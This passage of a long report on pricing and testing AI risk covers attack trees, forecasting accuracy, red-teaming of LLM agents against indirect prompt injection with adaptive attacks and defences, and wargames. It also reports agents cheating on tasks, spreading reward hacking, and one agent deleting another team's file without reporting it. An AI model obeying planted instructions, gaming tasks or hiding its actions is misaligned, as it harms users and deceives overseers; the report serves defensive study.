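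The attack tree for the payments agent does not meet that condition. The fraudster will spend up to $10,000, and can either set up a false supplier or get into a real supplier's email. Suppose that this fraudster accounts for the whole $100,000 of expected loss, and that the check on new suppliers and the telephone call cost the company $30,000 a year each. Either control alone would prevent almost none of the loss, because the fraudster would take the other route, so the company would reject both if it judged them one at a time. Together they would prevent the whole loss, so the company should spend $60,000 on them, or 60 per cent of the expected loss.

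So 37 per cent is a poor limit for a budget when attackers can switch routes. The more basic rule still applies, which is to compare sets of defences by what they cost and how much expected loss they remove. This comparison can give the company a reason to drop a control, unlike a claim that the control is necessary.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

People can apply the rule only if they can estimate the expected loss at least roughly. Gordon and Loeb limited their model to losses short of catastrophe, and many arguments about future AI concern much larger losses.

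Two underwriters might consider a story in which a stolen AI system causes $10 trillion of damage. One puts the chance at 1 in a million per year and the other at 1 in a billion. The expected yearly loss is $10 million by the first estimate and $10,000 by the second, so the 37 per cent ceiling would be either $3.7 million or $3,700. Nobody could collect enough data in a lifetime to tell which underwriter was right. A writer can also make the loss a thousand times larger by adding one sentence. Nobody can say with any confidence that this makes the story a thousand times less likely, so whoever tells the most extreme story would end up setting the budget.

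Carpenter and colleagues see this danger but don't solve it. Their model assumes that the average loss is finite and that policymakers care only about averages, with no extra aversion to ruin. They warn that assigning a massive or infinite loss to a single imagined event could make the risks of AI outweigh any benefit. They sensibly advise regulators not to impose the strictest rules just because an exercise concluded with the end of the world, but they don't say what number to use instead.

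Insurance handles the problem by capping the losses it covers. The US terrorism insurance programme covers up to $100 billion a year, while the worst modelled nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack would cost as much as $625 billion, according to an estimate cited by the U.S. Treasury. The cap makes the risk insurable by leaving up to $525 billion of it unpriced. Limited liability similarly caps what AI developers can lose. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so even with perfect estimates it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond $50 billion in a $10 trillion disaster.

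Estimates can still help people choose between defences against the same disaster. If one measure would halve its chance and another would cut it by a tenth for the same money, the first is better whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. But the estimates aren't enough to decide how much to spend in total.

### How well people have forecast AI

Estimates of an imagined attack's expected cost are only as reliable as the people who supply the probabilities, so forecasters' past accuracy on questions about AI matters.

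In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

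These four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent misses would be, because a single mistake about the pace of AI progress would produce all four. The forecasters also didn't underrate new technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and they expected far more carbon capture than there was. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend.

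Forecasters did better in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the top score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7. On a set of hacking tasks, they forecast 62 per cent and the result was 82. They also did worse on effects in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. A single event at 30 per cent proves little, but the pattern is a problem for scenario pricing, because underwriters would have to price consequences,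 for which there is less data than for test scores, where people can extend trends.

AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasts of AI progress on the website Metaculus had an average score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers (higher is better).

Metaculus now runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. On a yes-or-no question, that lead is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 50.6 per cent instead of 50, a relative increase of about 1.3 per cent. A year earlier, the lead had been 20 points, a relative increase of about 22 per cent. Wilson (2026) reports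 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it had fallen to 0.26 points by summer. Chance could easily explain either of the 2026 leads.

Bots this good could make dark speculation much cheaper, since an agency could have them attach probabilities and costs to hundreds of stories in a day. The agency would need to choose the bots carefully. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points and did much worse than the team of the best ten.

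Still, the Metaculus questions, which range from petrol prices to elections, resolve within months. The same limit applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI models with superforecasters on a different set of questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes that AI has caught up. It also points out that short-term questions limit what any such contest can show. The firm has an obvious interest in the first point, but the second is correct.

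The 2022 tournament allows a rough check on whether skill at short-term questions carries over to catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Had the more accurate forecasters agreed on whether an AI catastrophe was likely, that would have been a reason to trust their view. For now, an agency can't use accuracy scores to choose between an underwriter who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent. The tournament's next large group of questions is due to be resolved in 2030.

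## Red teaming: attacking the systems that exist

Once its agent is running, the payments company can hire a red team to attack the agent and see which attacks succeed, so the company doesn't have to leave every question to forecasters. The results are facts about one system and the people or programs that attacked it. Applying them to other attackers, or to systems not yet built, takes further argument.

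### From scope to retest

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, ran a public red-teaming competition in late 2025 on *indirect prompt injection*. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. For example, an attacker could write an invoice with hidden instructions for the payments agent to change a supplier's bank details.

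The organisers began by writing 41 scenarios and choosing 13 AI models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, an agent sorts its user's email, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

Each contestant controlled one fixed piece of text that the agent would read, could see the whole conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. Real attackers rarely know this much, but giving contestants this information still makes sense in a test, because a patient fraudster may eventually learn most of it.

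Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI model graded the reply. Defining success beforehand prevents its meaning from drifting, as the meaning of "without anybody noticing" did in the payments exchange.

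By this standard 8,648 attacks succeeded, including some against every model. That works out at less than $5 in prize money for each one. In a larger challenge earlier in the year, Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 and got 62,000 successful attacks, at less than $3 each. (Prize money leaves out the unpaid hours of everyone who won nothing.)

Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American governments' AI institutes. It published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on one freely downloadable model and none of which had worked on the closed models.

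In a retest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the same models and on two others. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap comes from the selection, since some of the attacks were chosen because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro but none because they had beaten Gemini 3 Pro. The retest also doesn't show how the newer model would fare against people trying to beat it.

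### Why the attacker has to adapt

An *adaptive attack* is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Researchers learned to insist on such attacks from a decade of work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. Many defences did very well against a fixed set of altered pictures, but in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of them by adjusting the attack to each defence. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo*. The designers of those thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks, so it isn't enough for designers to attack their own work, perhaps because they tend to stop once it seems to hold.

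A fixed list of attacks mostly tests whether the defence recognises the attacks on that list. A filter could block every forged invoice in a published collection by learning a few stock phrases, but a fraudster whose invoice is blocked will reword it. To measure the effect of this feedback, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave an attacking model the same number of tries either independently or in sequence, with earlier results visible. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see its earlier results, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

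### Twelve defences attacked again

The most thorough demonstration for language models came in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules.

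The researchers used four families of attack:

- *Gradient methods* calculate which small changes to the text would push the model furthest towards the attacker's goal.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they work.
- *Search* keeps a pool of attacks, has a model vary the best ones, and repeats.
- *Human red-teaming* relied on an online competition with more than 500 participants.

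All four methods follow the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and using the best to write the next batch. Depending on the method, the attacker could inspect the model's internals, see the probability it gave each possible word, or see only its replies.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 96–98% for RPO |
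| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The gap between fixed tests and the search attack is clearest for two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences.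 Many of the successful attacks looked like a necessary part of the user's task, so reminding the model of the task didn't help.

Human contestants did even better. On a selection of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent, while the contestants between them succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the program.

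These results show that none of the 12 defences is sufficient against a determined attacker, but they don't show what share of real attacks the defences would stop. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much an attack would cost. In some tests the attacker also saw the filter's confidence scores, which few fraudsters would see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A company whose threat model includes only fraudsters with budgets of up to $10,000 would need a test that gives the attacker the same budget and access.

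### Defences tested in 2026

Ma and colleagues ran a test closer to that. Their attacker learns only whether its attacks succeed, as a thief could by watching a bank account, and gets six rounds to improve them. When PIGuard protected an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, it stopped every fixed attack but let through 28 per cent of the adapted ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let through 4.6 per cent. PIGuard's measured failure rate has therefore ranged from 0 to 71 per cent, depending on the attacker, the model and the tasks, so a single figure means very little without those conditions.

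Defences that limit what an agent can do held up better than those that try to recognise malicious text. Progent restricts the agent to the tools needed for the user's request. CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and prevents outsiders' text from triggering sensitive actions. Against the GPT-4o-mini agent, the adapted attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time with Progent and 6.4 per cent with a similar system called DRIFT. Progent's designers had reported roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent under their own adaptive attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), by LaunchSafe Research. The tests differ, but a higher figure from independent testers is unsurprising.

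Agents often get much less useful work done with this protection. With DRIFT, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 70.2 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. Ma also led the design of ROPE, another defence that did well, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

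OpenAI has tried to build the adaptive attacker into training. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, trains alongside defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for valid attacks, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting them while still finishing their work. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model up to then. Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect this to help. Nasr and colleagues note that classifiers became meaningfully robust only when they were trained against attacks optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used.

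### What a failure to break in shows

Suppose the company's testers send the payments agent 300 forged invoices and it pays none of them. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the calculation Uchibeke applied to 790 contest sessions puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate at about 3/300, or 1 per cent.

An upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate gives little assurance against an attacker who can make more attempts than the testers did. If one forged invoice in 1,000 would get through, testers who send 300 have a 74 per cent chance of missing the weakness. A fraudster who sends 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

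The larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. It would be valid if future fraudsters picked their invoices at random from the same set, but an adaptive attacker looks for invoices outside that set.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, describes an attacker built from 16 AI agents that share notes and a list of their best attempts. It was tested on 100 scenarios in which an agent should ignore an instruction unrelated to its task. In one comparison, three of Google's smaller models each served as the attacker against Gemini 4 Argon, with 150 tries per scenario, and none succeeded in any scenario. With no successes in 100 scenarios, the usual calculation puts the share of such scenarios open to attack below 3 per cent. When Argon itself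 was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 with the same number of tries, and in 34 with up to 320.

The target had not changed, so the bound was a fair summary of the weaker attackers' results but did not reliably predict how the next attacker would do. Access also mattered, since one of the smaller models, which had failed every time, succeeded in 8 scenarios when it could read Argon's private reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that Google puts around its models, and the planted instructions asked for harmless actions. The figures therefore measure how readily the model itself follows planted instructions, not how often thefts would occur.

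The same caution applies when a larger test finds no successful attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive program on nine defensive set-ups that guarded secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.02 per cent. But they came from one program that built each round on the last, so they amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent tests. A better reason for confidence is that the check follows fixed rules, which the wording of an attack cannot change. It could still miss a secret in a form that it doesn't look for.

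Nasr and colleagues say that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly such a failure supports the defence depends on how hard the testers tried, so a report that gives only the number of successes is nearly useless. Reports should also give the testers' skill, access, time and number of attempts.

### Rates and existence

In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate for any model. But contestants got it to take 13 of the 37 harmful actions in the main rounds at least once. The rate is useful to a company that can absorb a few losses and wants to predict how many it will have, but the 13 actions matter more to a company that one successful attack could ruin. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out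 of ideas.

A similar distinction applies when the agent is the one misbehaving. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. For each of 20 models, it calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

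The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps might be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Each score is also an average across 25 scenarios, so an agent that never cheats in 24 of them and cheats a fifth of the time in the other would score 0.8 per cent. A buyer whose work resembles that one scenario should expect a rate nearer 20 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

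Even the lowest score shows that the behaviour exists, and other experiments show how easily its rate changes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and varied the instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33 per cent of the time. Strict rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced this to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning.

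The presence of other agents makes a larger difference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did so when they saw that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Testing agents singly would therefore have badly underestimated the risk from a group like the one that broke into Hugging Face, whose members read one another's messages.

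Measured rates may also be too low because the tests miss some cheating. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, treats its figures as lower bounds. AISI also warns that more capable models could do more harm each time they cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The risk could therefore grow even if the rate stays the same or falls. If a new model cheats half as often but does three times the damage each time, the expected harm goes up by half.

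### From present models to later ones

Particular attacks soon stop working well. Kurakin and colleagues report that the attacks people devised in Gray Swan's competition now work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Rankings also change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break in the 2025 competition, but Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models are among the best in Gray Swan's current test of prompt injection. They do less well in its test of cheating, so a good score against one kind of adversary is weak evidence of how a model will do against another.

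Human attackers also seem to have lost their advantage over programs. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues still described people as the stronger attackers. By July 2026 GPT-Red had found working attacks in more of the competition's scenarios than the human contestants had. Dziemian and colleagues had described their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to such attacks, because the contestants knew so much. With hindsight, the bound applied only to attackers no more skilled than the contestants.

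Attacks carry over between models of the same period, though unevenly. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15 to 50 per cent of the attacks that work on one model also work on another. The rate depends on the direction of transfer. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. An attack that beats the most robust model available is therefore probably the best guide to weaknesses that models share, and perhaps to those that the next generation will inherit.

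Three broader findings have lasted. Fixed tests made defences look stronger than they were, for image classifiers in 2018 and for language models in 2025 and 2026. Strict limits on an agent's actions have generally been a more reliable defence than the model's own judgement. And a strong enough attacker has found a way to beat each new generation of models that these teams have tested, up to and including Gemini 4 Argon.

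A separate question is whether attackers are pulling ahead. Each of Google's models attacked itself and each of the others in 100 scenarios, with 150 tries per scenario. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the defending model resisted all 150 tries.

| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
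| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

In each row the target stays the same, and the strongest attacker does the most damage. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection will remain a threat as models improve. But when each model faces an attacker of its own generation, the figures are 17, 82, 73 and 87, which give no sign that defence is losing. Argon isn't one of Google's small Flash models, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable. The danger is greatest for a system that stays in service while attackers move on to newer models.

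The table also shows how badly a trend can mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the first three attackers in 76, 77 and 73 scenarios. Extrapolating from those numbers would have given about 70 for the next attacker, but the result was 34. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at other kinds of hacking might give advance warning, since Argon also scored far higher than the other attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs more data because the comparison included only five attackers.

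### Testing the payments agent

The company can take the budget for its own exercise from its threat model, which gives the outside fraudster $10,000 to spend. It connects a copy of the agent to a simulated bank, offers $10,000 in prizes, and defines success as any payment to an account that doesn't belong to a supplier who is owed the money. Testers see the agent's instructions, because a real fraudster might get hold of them. The report includes the cost of carrying out each successful attack, which the company can enter in its attack tree. After making repairs, the company reruns the old attacks to check that the repairs work, and pays the testers to find new attacks.

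The exercise should give the agent its work the way staff do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to outside documents. When PIGuard was defending GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time if the user spelled out the whole task and 54 per cent if the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. "Pay the attached invoice" lies in between, because the sender of the invoice fills in the amount and the account. The company could have the agent take both from the company's purchase records, so that a forged invoice could change much less. If the company runs several agents that share notes, it should also test them together.

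When the company replaces the model inside the agent, it will have to repeat the test, because the result of no payments on 300 forged invoices applies only to the old model. The rule in the payment software that refuses any account off the approved list doesn't depend on the model, so the company can keep relying on its tests of that rule, provided the new agent can't edit the list.

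## Wargames: what invented crises can and cannot show

A red team can show the payments company whether its agent will pay a forged invoice. A wargame can help to answer questions about people that a red team can't, such as whether the employee who approves new suppliers reads beyond the agent's summary, or whether a manager would stop the agent on the day the month's accounts are due.

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, uses the game designer Peter Perla's definition, under which a wargame involves no real forces and the players' decisions and the events of the game affect each other. A computer simulation running by itself doesn't qualify, because it has no players. Neither does a meeting at which people only talk, which professionals call a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, complains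 that organisations often hold a BOGSAT and report it as a game. He distinguishes the two by checking whether the record contains plans, decisions and outcomes, or only what people said.

### How a game runs

Organisers first write a *scenario*, which sets out the starting situation and each side's goals and resources. A scenario for the payments company might begin at four o'clock on the last Friday of the month, when the agent reports that a regular supplier has changed banks. The company owes that supplier $400,000, due that day. Each player takes a *role*, such as the finance manager, the employee who approves suppliers or the supplier's accounts clerk. A separate team may play the thief.

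Play proceeds in *moves*. The players decide what to do, and a control team works out the consequences, which is called *adjudication*. If the finance manager phones the bank, for example, the control team decides whether anyone answers and whether the bank can recall the money. The players learn the result and move again. Afterwards, in a *debrief*, they explain why they acted as they did. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) cites an estimate by Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody captures it immediately.

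Adjudication can be rigid or free. In a rigid game, fixed rules and tables determine what happens, so if they represent reality well, people can learn something from who won. In a free game, umpires use their judgement. Sometimes they first decide what situation they need for the next move, then work out what must have happened to produce it. Rubel accepts this as a way to teach or to find flaws in a plan, but not to see who would win.

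Rigid games have a weakness too, because many use dice. In one teaching game at the college, a small fleet crushed a larger one after a run of lucky rolls. It scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, and the chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A fluke like that would hardly matter over a thousand plays of the same game, but most wargames are played only once, so it can decide the result.

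### Knowledge and "valid-looking garbage"

Wargames suit problems too poorly defined to solve by calculation, and Rubel argues that they produce correspondingly loose knowledge, which he calls "indicative". A game can point to possibilities and to how one event might lead to another, but applying this to the real world takes judgement.

Some findings are firmer because they concern parts of the game that aren't simulated. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster, rather than expect it to arrive automatically. That rule also applied outside the game. The orders and reports that players send each other are real communication too, so Rubel would treat a record of them much like experimental data, though usually from an experiment run only once.

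Other findings, which wargamers call *artifacts*, come from the game itself and would not occur outside it. Weuve and colleagues mention a naval officer who kept his radars off in a computer game until the program switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He inferred from the switch that missiles were on the way, so he turned the radars on and fired at them. He had learned how the program worked, which would not help him at sea. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel describes looking into players' complaints about a computer model of air combat. The model gave friendly aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Somebody had entered that figure before night-vision equipment came into use, and nobody had noticed it since.

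A more serious case is the US Navy's Global War Game of 2000. Commanders on the brink of war had to act very quickly to avoid heavy losses, and they won decisively. The report afterwards praised the speed that computer networks had given them. But the game's directors had pressed the small control cell playing the national leadership to make quick, aggressive decisions. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks this invalidated the conclusion. A real government might have hesitated, and then the commanders' fast networks would have helped much less.

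Weuve and colleagues listed how each part of a game can fail. The right-hand column below applies some of these failures to a game about the payments agent.

| Part of the game | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The organisers have settled the outcome in advance | The sponsor wants a larger security budget, so the theft succeeds whatever the players do |
| Scenario | The briefing is too specific | It mentions the supplier's new bank account, so everybody checks it |
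| Models | Someone uses a model outside the conditions it was made for | Umpires estimate how fast the bank can recall a transfer from figures for cheques |
| Players | They lack the experience for their roles, or get bored | A trainee plays the finance director |
| Controllers | They wave a difficulty away and keep no record of it | The thief acquires a password, and nobody writes down how |
| Analysis | The report treats the game as proof | "The game validated our controls" |
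| Audience | Players behave differently because of who is watching | With the chief executive in the room, nobody ignores an alarm |

The failure with passwords is especially easy to miss. Umpires in a hurry often have to assume that something works, and Rubel accepts this if they keep track of their assumptions. If they don't, an executive reading the report can't tell what the players achieved from what the umpires gave them.

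A game can also produce a sound warning that planners fail to act on. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese staff officers gamed their plan. Historians have often stressed that the umpires brought back a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends the umpires, because the hit came from an unlikely dice roll for a type of bomber that seldom hit ships. He thinks the real mistake was how the planners responded when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet during its attack on the island. The plan depended on surprise, and the planners didn't even add more searches in that direction. The Americans did ambush the fleet. The game had not predicted this, but the possibility had come up while there was still time to prepare for it.

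### Why games persuade people

*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) offers a psychological explanation of how games affect players. Unlike someone reading a novel, a player has to act on the story, explain the decision to other people and take responsibility for what follows. Perla and McGrady think this makes a game more like real experience than a book or film is, and so leaves players better prepared even for crises that differ from the one they played.

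The evidence for this is thin. Perla and McGrady cite an experiment in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, as if the story had briefly made them doubt it. But they admit that this "doesn't prove much". The historical record is mixed. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, but a 2004 game didn't seem to help the Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

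If Perla and McGrady are right, a game can persuade its players of something false as easily as something true. Their main example is Dark Winter, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack, in which the former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The organisers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which they consider a plain error. At that rate, one case leads to 10⁴ = 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection, compared with 3⁴ = 81 if each person infects three others. Nunn later told Congress about the players' "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said that the country was unprepared. It may well have been, but the players' desperation was poor evidence for it, because the organisers' figure had made the outbreak almost impossible to stop.

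Organisers can also mislead players by leaving things out. Perla and McGrady call one form of this the "sanitary fantasy", in which nobody on the organisers' side misbehaves and nothing embarrassing happens. The designer of a game about the Iraq war would have included insurgents and alliances, but probably not American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, although the scandal changed how the Arab world saw the United States. A finance department designing its own game might include a cunning thief but leave out a director who shares passwords to save time.

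### Testing role-play against real conflicts

Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, ran a more systematic test of whether acting out a conflict helps predict how it will end.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used real conflicts with the details disguised. Students each received a role and a description of the situation, then acted it out in groups. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two players represented the nurses, two represented management and one was a mediator. Most groups took 45 to 90 minutes, then chose from a list the decision that matched their own. Other students only read about a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and 21 of them did the same.

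That study covered six conflicts. Two commentaries on it suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. It also dropped one of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

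| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
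| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| **Average** | **28** | **31 (354)** | **31 (101)** | **62 (105)** |

(The students' average was 32 per cent in Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, an earlier version that counted three more forecasts.)

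The game theorists did no better than students using their own judgement, and hardly better than guessing. Green had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answer was highest for game theorists, at 50 per cent, compared with 40 for role-play and 30 for students' judgement.

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 (2⁸) times. Repeating the role-play helped further, as the groups' most common decision was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

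The conflict that Green dropped was the one in which game theorists had done better, by 84 per cent to 76. It concerned a drug company's board, and the consumers on the other side had no part in the role-play. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, had argued for excluding it because the opposing parties didn't interact. That reason is fair, and Armstrong had already written that role-play works best for interactions, but the exclusion came after the results were known. With the conflict included, role-play averages 63 per cent and the game theorists 37, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

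Green concedes a more important objection, that he tested game theorists rather than game theory. He found no sign that any of them had built a formal model, and in the first study they averaged less than 40 minutes per conflict. But those who took longer did no better, and neither did those with more experience.

Armstrong defends the study against several other criticisms. He argues, for instance, that its design favoured the game theorists, because they had all volunteered, while many of the students just happened to be in class that day. But he was hardly a neutral judge, since the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts came from his own earlier research, and he had told Green that the paper would be accepted if Green answered the reviewers' concerns reasonably.

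Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green says. Also, for all but two conflicts, Green and Armstrong drew up the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over, so they could be sure it contained something close to the right answer. A planner facing a new kind of crisis may not think of the right answer.

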